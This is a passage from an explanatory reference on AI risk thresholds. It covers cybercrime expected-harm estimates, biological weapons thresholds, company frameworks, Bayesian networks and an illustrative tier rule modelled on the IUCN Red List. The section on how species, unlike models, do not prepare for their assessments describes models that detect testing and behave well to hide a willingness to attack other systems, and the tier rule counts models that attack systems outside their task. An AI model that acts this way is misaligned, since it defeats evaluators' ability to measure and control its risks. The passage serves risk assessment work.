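| Data theft, large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of elite attack | about 160 | 0.1–1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |

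The total is $67.9 billion a year. Only two of its inputs, the $500 billion and the 60% success rate against large firms, come directly from outside evidence. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview completing the simulated network attack in six of ten runs, and using it assumes that criminals would succeed against real companies as often as the model did in the simulation. Anterola and colleagues got 8.4% when they multiplied the chances of passing each stage of such an attack, using figures from the SaferAI study. They leave the sevenfold gap between the two rates as an open question.

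The authors chose the remaining figures, setting the number of attempts, success rate and damage for each of the ten kinds of attack so that the total would be $500 billion. They also guessed the 10–20% rise in attempts for the more common attacks and the other success rates with AI.

The model's test result has surprisingly little effect on the answer. If $p$ is its completion rate in the simulated attack, the added harm in billions of dollars is

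$$H = 49.9 + 30p.$$

By this calculation, publicly releasing even a model that never completed the attack would add $49.9 billion in harm a year, nearly all of it from phishing, fraud and other common crime. That is about 50 times the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference, so a $1 billion limit cannot help a developer decide which completion rate is too high. Their completion floor does not depend on these dollar figures.

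The $67.9 billion estimate also leaves out two large effects. It assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, which makes it too high, and Anterola and colleagues call it an upper bound for that reason. But it counts only extra attacks and ignores any improvement in the ones criminals already make. If existing attackers reached the success rates in the first six rows of the table, they would do another $96.5 billion of damage a year, which is more than the whole estimate, so the estimate is not an upper bound.

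### Which conclusions survive

Every result is proportional to the baseline. The table shows the added harm, in billions of dollars a year, under different kinds of access.

| Access to the model | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public service | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public service with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
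| Vetted users only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Developer's staff only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The conclusion about public access holds because added harm stays above $1 billion across the range, and would do so even with a much lower baseline. Americans and others reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If that were the world's entire loss, public access would still add about $2.3 billion. At the central baseline, $18.25 billion in added harm would remain even if defenders used AI to cancel all the added harm from common crime.

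The conclusion about vetted access is much weaker. The estimated added harm stays below $1 billion across the range of baselines, but the estimate depends on guesses about how well vetting, monitoring and other safeguards work. For attacks on large firms, Anterola and colleagues assume that these measures remove 99.1% of the added harm. If the measures removed 95%, the total would be about $1.05 billion at the central baseline, just over the threshold. The authors cite no measurements for these percentages and treat their result as a target for auditors to check.

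The $1 billion reference is also a poor match for the estimate. It comes from California's definition of a catastrophe, which concerns a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. In the model, only attacks on critical infrastructure and on whole nations do more than $1 billion of damage each, and AI adds about $10 million a year in expected harm from those attacks, or one extra successful attack roughly every 380 years. A regulator concerned with catastrophes would learn more from the $10 million figure than from the $67.9 billion, but the smaller figure rests entirely on the authors' guesses.

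The model can still illustrate how to derive a capability threshold from a risk limit. Suppose defenders do cancel the added harm from common crime. At the central baseline, the remaining harm is $0.25+30p$ billion, which reaches $1 billion when the completion rate is 2.5%. With a baseline of $100 billion, the threshold rises to 16%, and with $1 trillion it falls to 0.8%. Uncertainty about the baseline alone therefore changes the threshold by a factor of almost 20, and the other inputs are also guesses.

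### Why biology has no figure

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and stopped before producing a number. Researchers can check guesses about cybercrime against breach reports and tests on simulated networks, but they have no such record for sophisticated biological attacks, because there have been effectively none in modern times. Nobody has observed how often a full attempt succeeds, and the number of deaths per success is hypothetical. Experts could still estimate all three quantities, but nobody could check the estimates against real attacks.

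The method also needs an estimate for each stage of an attack, because help at one stage may matter far more than help at another. Suppose planning already succeeds 80% of the time and a later stage, which depends on practical skill, succeeds 1% of the time. Perfect planning advice would raise the overall chance of success by only a quarter, but raising the later stage to 10% would multiply it by ten. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning. The paper found no test that was hard enough for current models, independently validated and able to cover the whole process.

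Earlier studies each provide some of the missing evidence. In a 2024 RAND exercise, attack plans from teams with an AI model did not differ significantly in quality from those of teams without one. But RAND scored whole plans and did not estimate the chance of passing each stage. Anthropic's trials cover more of the process, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

The authors describe a threshold that might work once experts have estimated each stage. It would be crossed if, for example, the chance of success more than doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, with the gain concentrated in the stages that now hold attackers back. The rule would be fairly precautionary, because a little over a 10% chance of such a gain would be enough. The authors also warn that automated laboratories and specialised design tools may be weakening the practical barriers, so a reassuring estimate could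 soon be out of date.

### What companies say they will accept

Few companies have stated a limit to compare such estimates with. In a December 2025 review of 12 companies' safety frameworks, Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that almost none defined acceptable risk in numbers. They gave the frameworks overall scores between 8% and 35%.

Some companies do use numbers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Magic, which develops coding models, sets a threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled cyberattackers' productivity, but it later dropped that figure.

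None of these is a complete limit on risk. xAI's definition states how severe the harm is but not what probability of it is acceptable, while the other two concern cost and productivity. A tenfold fall in the cost of an attack could be trivial if few people want to carry it out, or disastrous if thousands do.

### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also object that most cyber thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs. They propose *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which each link describes how one variable changes the probabilities of another. When new evidence arrives, an assessor can update every variable that depends on it.

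Consider a small invented network for phishing. An assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model writes scam emails as well as an expert. Such emails fool 12% of recipients, while ordinary ones fool 4%, so the expected success rate is 5.6%. The model then passes a writing test that 90% of expert-level models pass, along with 30% of weaker ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it writes at expert level rises to

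$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.3\times0.8}\approx 43\%.$$

The expected success rate rises to 7.4%. The network shows how much the result should change the estimated risk and how much uncertainty remains, whereas a yes-or-no threshold would record only that the model had passed.

Networks can also combine expert opinion with data by treating an opinion as a certain number of observations. If experts expect a 10% success rate and the assessor weights their view as 20 trials, it counts as two successes in 20. If 16 of 80 real trials then succeed, the combined estimate is 18 in 100, or 18%. Jackson and colleagues point to ecological risk assessment, where researchers already combine sparse data and expert judgement this way.

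A larger network requires many more probabilities. A variable that depends on five yes-or-no factors needs one for each of their 32 combinations, and experts may have evidence for only a few. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to begin with small or medium-sized networks for a few critical thresholds.

SaferAI's team already uses Bayesian networks for its cyber estimates, but with important simplifications. The team assumes that attackers can succeed only by the routes it included, and it leaves out the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it succeeds more often. It warns that tests which fail to draw out a model's full ability would make every estimate too low at once, and that this could outweigh any other source of uncertainty. A network can represent that error only if its designers include it.

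### False precision and hidden guesses

The strongest reason to distrust these figures is that a calculation can make a guess look like a measurement. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the answer they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". For example, if a company lowers each of five probabilities by a fifth, each may still look reasonable, but their product falls by two thirds. To make such manipulation harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate each step, involving outsiders and letting regulators check the work.

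Defenders of expected-harm thresholds reply that capability thresholds depend on the same guesses but leave them unstated. Suppose a company adds safeguards costing $50 million when a model scores 50% on a test, but not when it scores 40%. If the company is weighing costs against benefits, it must believe that the safeguards prevent at least $50 million of expected harm at the higher score and less at the lower one. It may never have written that belief down, in which case outsiders can't check it.

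This reply is a convincing argument for publishing estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate. Anterola and colleagues published the arithmetic behind the $67.9 billion figure, so anyone can find that the simulated attack barely affects the total, or that the estimate leaves out improvements in existing attacks. Nobody could check Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" in this way.

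Published estimates can also be publicly shown to be wrong and then improved. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in cybercrime damage and losses stay flat, something in the model is probably wrong. A real rise is harder to attribute to a particular cause, because AI models and criminal methods change at the same time. SaferAI's team therefore hopes to register predictions before controlled studies of how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, so that it can compare them with independent results.

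## A tier rule built from the Red List's methods, and where the comparison fails

The table compares eight cases, three from the Red List and five from AI, on the five questions that apply to any threshold. The last case is expected harm.

| Case | Why this number? | Would another assessor agree? | When evidence is missing | Costs of error | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red List thresholds | Part theory, part trial and error | Yes, with the same inputs | Assessors skip the criterion | IUCN accepts false alarms but sets no limit | Fixed since 2001 |
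| Red List inputs | Definitions matter as much as numbers | Often not | Assessors infer from partial surveys | Misdirected money or a missed species | 16 updates to the guidance |
| Red List uncertainty rules | Mild caution, chosen by judgement | Only with the same ranges and attitude | Data Deficient, with no deadline | A longer list or a missed species | Reassessment at "appropriate intervals" |
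| Training compute | Near the largest runs of the day (EU), no stated reason (California) | Almost always, with the training records | Rarely a problem | Needless paperwork or an unexamined model | Commission (EU), legislature (California) |
| Biological weapons | Anthropic's threat analysis, with no published calculation | Doubtful, because tests conflicted | Safeguards unless tests rule out a crossing | Blocked research or a pandemic | By the company |
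| Cyberattacks | Mostly words, such as "many" | Doubtful | Varies by company | Blocked defensive work or a major attack | By the company |
| AI research | A doubling, which is a round number | Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 | The company may act on a forecast | Needless delay or too little time for safety work | By the company |
| Expected harm | $1 billion, borrowed from California's law | Unlikely, because most inputs are guesses | Experts or authors estimate | In dollars, but very uncertain | New estimates as inputs change |

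Nobody derived any of these numbers from a demonstrated link to harm, although population theory comes fairly close to providing one for two of the Red List's criteria. Nor has anyone stated how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. When assessors disagree, it is usually over an input or a definition. For example, Jackson and colleagues note that companies often don't specify whether a cyber threshold refers to a novice or an expert using the model.

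Training compute is the most repeatable measure but one of the least relevant to a model's dangers. Expected harm measures the danger directly, though estimates of it are mostly guesses.

The cases differ most in how they treat missing evidence and in who revises the thresholds. When evidence is missing, IUCN can leave a species without a risk category, whereas Anthropic can add safeguards. IUCN changes its criteria through a formal procedure, while AI companies can rewrite their own policies.

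*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Google DeepMind's framework only 10% for defining its thresholds in numbers. But vague wording is sometimes deliberate. Microsoft, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), defends qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while risk assessment is still developing. The need for flexibility is a good reason to let the tests change, but it would be easier to hold a company to numerical thresholds.

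### An illustrative rule

The following rule for cyberattacks, including its numbers, is an illustration invented for this reference. No developer or regulator has adopted it. Tier 1 requires ordinary safeguards, Tier 2 adds screening and monitoring, and Tier 3 limits the model to vetted users.

| Indicator | Tier 2 from | Tier 3 from |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks completed | 5% | 50% |
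| Newly disclosed flaws exploited | 20% | 60% |
| Novices' success with the model, relative to without it | 2 times | 5 times |
| Tests in which the model attacks systems outside its task | 1% | 10% |
| Estimated added damage a year | $100 million | $1 billion |

1. Any one indicator can place a model in a tier, and the highest result counts.
2. Assessors give each result as a best estimate with a range, here a 95% interval.
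3. Before testing, whoever sets the thresholds declares whether the best estimate or the cautious end of the range decides the tier. The choice is the same for every model, and assessors publish both readings.
4. If a missing result could raise the tier, the model carries the label "insufficient evidence". Its default tier is the one that a cautious reading of the other results supports, and never below Tier 2. The developer has 90 days to supply the result, after which the model moves up one tier.
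5. An outside body reviews the assessment, repeats at least one test of its choice and may publish its disagreements.
6. The thresholds stay fixed, but guidance on running the tests can change at any time. Anyone who changes a threshold must reclassify earlier models under both versions.

The five indicators cover different routes to harm. Akçakaya and colleagues credit the Red List with combining information on threats to a species, its biological traits, and symptoms such as a falling population. The first two indicators measure what the model can do, the fourth measures how it behaves, and the third and fifth take into account the people who might use it.

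The last indicator has the same role as criterion E, the probability of extinction. It can raise a model's tier, but a low estimate cannot cancel a high result on another indicator. One reason is that *Models used for Red List assessments underestimate climate-related extinction risk* found that criterion E classified species later than the criterion on projected decline and gave too little warning. An earlier study found the reverse, so neither kind of evidence always gives warning first.

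The fourth step departs from the Red List, whose assessors can skip a criterion when they have no data. Biologists rarely benefit from leaving a species uncounted, but a developer might skip a test it expects its model to do badly on. The default tier removes most of the incentive to do so, and the deadline prevents a temporary label from becoming permanent.

The sixth step copies IUCN's division between fixed criteria and changing guidance, and the guidance needs as much scrutiny as the thresholds. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI research at five times the normal rate of improvement on a capability index. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on that index. Measured from a model that scored 152 and came out 61 days earlier, the rate of improvement was 3.29 times normal. Measured from Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 in November 2025, it was 2.66 times normal. Anterola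 and colleagues use the second comparison because the first covers less than three months. Both results are below five, but if the threshold had been three, the choice of comparison would have decided whether the model crossed it.

### The rule applied to an invented model

Suppose a developer has finished four of the five tests on a new model. The trial with novices is still under way.

| Indicator | Result and range | Best estimate | Cautious reading |
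|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 0 of 20: 0% (0–17%) | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| New flaws exploited | 3 of 20: 15% (3–38%) | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| Help to novices | No result | Unknown | Unknown |
| Attacks outside the task | 0 of 400: 0% (0–0.9%) | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Added damage | $40 million ($5–300 million) | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |

The completed tests place the model in Tier 1 on the best estimates and Tier 2 on the cautious reading. The missing trial could raise the tier under either reading, so the model also carries the "insufficient evidence" label. It therefore defaults to Tier 2 for 90 days, whichever attitude the rule-setter declared.

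IUCN's mild caution would make no difference here. A risk tolerance of 0.40 moves each result a fifth of the way from the best estimate to the cautious end, if the scale is linear. The three doubtful results would become 3.4%, 19.6% and $92 million, all just below Tier 2, so caution suited to listing species would leave this model with ordinary safeguards, apart from the missing trial. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the safeguards cost and how much harm they prevent, as in the break-even calculation for biological weapons.

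The novice trial could have several outcomes.

| Trial result and range | Tier on best estimates | Tier on cautious reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (0.9–1.8) | 1 | 2 |
| 3 times (1.7–5.3) | 2 | 3 |
| 6 times (4–9) | 3 | 3 |

Any of these results removes the label. The second or third raises the tier under both readings. A reassuring trial can't lower the cautious reading to Tier 1, because three other indicators still point to Tier 2. Since a bad result on one indicator is enough to raise a model's tier, lowering it requires good results on all of them.

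The developer could narrow the ranges with more testing, but this is easier for some tests than others. Clearing the network test would take 72 runs if the model never succeeded. If the model kept exploiting 15% of new flaws, the developer would need more than 200 flaws to show that the true rate was below 20%, and there may not be that many suitable flaws. Before testing begins, the outside reviewer should check that a safe model could realistically pass, because with only 20 network runs the cautious reading would place every model in Tier 2, however harmless.

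### How often the rule would be wrong

Now suppose the tests are large enough that each indicator flags only 5% of safe models. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five indicators flags a safe model is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%, by the same arithmetic as for the Red List's criteria. A developer that released ten safe models would expect two or three false alarms. The rate is lower when the indicators tend to err together, and it would be 5% if all five always made the same mistakes.

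AI test scores are correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the report of a workshop of 22 specialists, takes a similar view of dangerous capabilities. It says they "tend to move in tandem", so a model good at creating malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

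These are correlations between scores, though, and false alarms could be much less correlated. Better models may score well on every test even if each test has different errors. The correlation between scores also depends on which tests are compared. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a general knowledge test. The table shows how much the correlation between errors could matter, assuming the errors are normally distributed. It includes 0.79 only as an example of a high value.

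| Correlation between errors | Any one of five flags a safe model | At least two of five do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 6% |
| 0.79 | 12% | 6% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Correlated errors reduce false alarms but make the indicators more likely to miss together. If testers prompt a model badly, it may score too low on every test, so the other four indicators would do little to catch what one misses.

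European water regulators have for years used the same kind of rule, called "one-out, all-out", in which a lake's worst biological indicator decides its status. Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes*, tested it on ten Polish lakes with five indicators, from algae to fish. They simulated 10,000 sets of measurements for each lake and compared the rule with averaging. When the worst-indicator rule misclassified a lake, it tended to rate it too strictly, and this tendency grew as measurements became less certain. Averaging made fewer of these errors but more often rated lakes too leniently.

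Moe and colleagues also considered giving the least certain indicator less weight or leaving it out. But the excluded indicator might be the first to respond to damage, and someone could choose the weights to get a desired result. An AI developer could do the same if it were allowed to decide, after testing, which results were unreliable.

The worst-indicator rule works better when the indicators measure different things. *Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters* (2013) found that the rule gave acceptable results when indicators responded to different pressures and uncertainty was not high. Adding indicators was especially problematic when they all measured the same pressure. For AI, this favours using five tests of different dangers over five tests of programming.

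A stricter rule would require at least two of the five indicators to flag a model. If the tests' errors are independent, this would cut the false alarm rate from 23% to 2%. But suppose a model is dangerous in only one way, and the relevant test has an 80% chance of detecting it. The other four tests each have a 5% chance of flagging it, the same as for a safe model. Requiring two indicators would then cut the chance of catching this model from 84% to 15%.

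Statisticians often make each test stricter instead. If each of the five indicators flagged 1% of safe models, together they would flag about 5%. With normally distributed errors, the chance of catching the dangerous model would then fall from 84% to 58%. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that such strict corrections can hide real risks, and recommends reporting results with and without the corrections.

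Repeating the test that raised the alarm is a better compromise. If the two tests' errors are independent, and the alarm stands only when both tests give the same result, false alarms fall to about 1% and the rule still detects the dangerous model 64% of the time. The second test would need new tasks and a different software set-up, or it might reproduce the original mistake. The developer could keep the stronger safeguards in place until the results arrived.

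All these calculations concern one kind of danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. There is a good case that it should, at least when the danger is catastrophic, because a model's safety in biology does not protect the victims of a cyberattack.

### Species do not prepare for their assessments

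Developers can train a model on material that resembles a test, and a model may detect that it is being tested, whereas a species cannot change its behaviour to stay off the Red List. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop raised both problems. Either could mean that a score no longer reflects the danger it represented when the threshold was set.

Developers often assess their own models too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes early audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the scope and sometimes could veto publication of bad results. Some audits combined several of these features. Some Red List assessors also have a stake in the result, such as specialists who fear losing funding, but a species has no owner who can control all access to it as a developer can with its model.

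The best reply is that independent testing can address much of this. An outside body could keep some tasks secret and replace them after each use. A regulator could assign assessors from a rotating list and give them a legal right to publish critical findings. The workshop's participants also wanted to bar organisations from auditing developers they provide services to. These measures work less well against a model that behaves differently under test, since it may recognise a new assessor as easily as the old one. The rule's fourth indicator is the most vulnerable to this, because a model could hide its willingness to attack other systems just by behaving well during the test.

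### Thresholds that have to last

IUCN waits five years before moving most species to a lower category, but the AI models of 2026 did not exist five years ago. Thresholds and tests can become uninformative within months, especially if models reach the top score.

AI assessors can respond by reclassifying models when the evidence changes. Caputo and colleagues recommend classifying a system repeatedly, from before its main training to after its release. The workshop's participants generally agreed that major new evidence, such as a much stronger model or a new kind of attack, should prompt an update to a risk model before the next scheduled review. The thresholds can still stay fixed, because a dangerous ability stays dangerous when newer models share it, unless defences improve.

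Fast progress also makes it tempting to keep moving the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic when companies compare each model with its predecessor or a rival, because every step looks small while the total risk grows.

The Red List has a similar weakness. It measures past decline over a limited period, so a species that people almost wiped out centuries ago can be listed as Least Concern if it has since been stable. IUCN responded by developing a second measure, the Green Status of Species, which compares a species with its historical baseline. An AI assessor could likewise publish a model's effect compared with both the latest rival and the tools available in a fixed year, such as 2021.

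### No catastrophes to count

Enough species have changed category on the Red List to allow a rough check on the system. *Analysing biodiversity and conservation knowledge products to support regional environmental assessments* describes a study of all bird species from 1988 to 2004 and of Australian species from 1750 to 2000. The researchers compared how often species moved to a worse category with the rates that criterion E implies. The rates were broadly consistent, except that far fewer Critically Endangered species died out than predicted, possibly because of conservation.

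No such check is possible for AI tiers. There are few frontier models, and nobody has observed the catastrophes that the highest tiers are meant to prevent. Clean test results cannot make up for this missing evidence when harmful behaviour is rare, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out. A model that behaves dangerously once in 10,000 requests has a 95% chance of passing 500 tests without an incident. A safe model would pass every time, so the result barely distinguishes the two.

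Researchers can still validate parts of a risk model by comparing its predictions with controlled trials. The workshop report adds that several risk models may rank the same safeguard as most helpful even when their estimates of damage differ widely. That would help a developer choose safeguards but not set the boundary between tiers, which depends on the absolute level of risk. In this respect, AI thresholds will probably remain less well founded than the Red List's as long as developers succeed in preventing disasters.

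### Separating assessment from action

IUCN intends a Red List category to describe extinction risk, not to dictate what people do. Governments and donors also have to consider costs, local priorities and the chance of success. Least Concern does not mean that a species needs no protection. Akçakaya and colleagues report disputes in which people saw a species' move to a safer category as a threat to the conservation work that had helped it. Until 2022, assessors could list a species as Near Threatened because it depended on conservation. IUCN ended this practice so that the category would describe risk alone.

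Unlike Red List categories, AI tiers are designed to trigger preset safeguards. Everyone involved in the assessment therefore knows the burdens a higher tier will bring, which puts pressure on the result. Red List assessments come under the same pressure wherever a law automatically protects threatened species.

Complete separation would remove much of the value of AI tiers, since a company could accept a high tier and then do very little. A partial separation seems better, in which an outside assessor sets and publishes the tier, and each tier carries minimum safeguards that the developer cannot waive. The developer or a regulator would decide on any further safeguards and give reasons. In the invented example, the assessor would report that the completed tests put the model in Tier 1 on the best estimates and Tier 2 on a cautious reading. The minimum safeguards would follow from the declared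 attitude and the missing trial. The developer or regulator would then weigh the benefits to defenders and decide whether to restrict the model to vetted users as well.

This arrangement would also help keep caution from building up unnoticed, as it can in a Red List assessment. With both readings published, whoever chooses the extra safeguards can start from the best estimate and decide once how much to allow for error.
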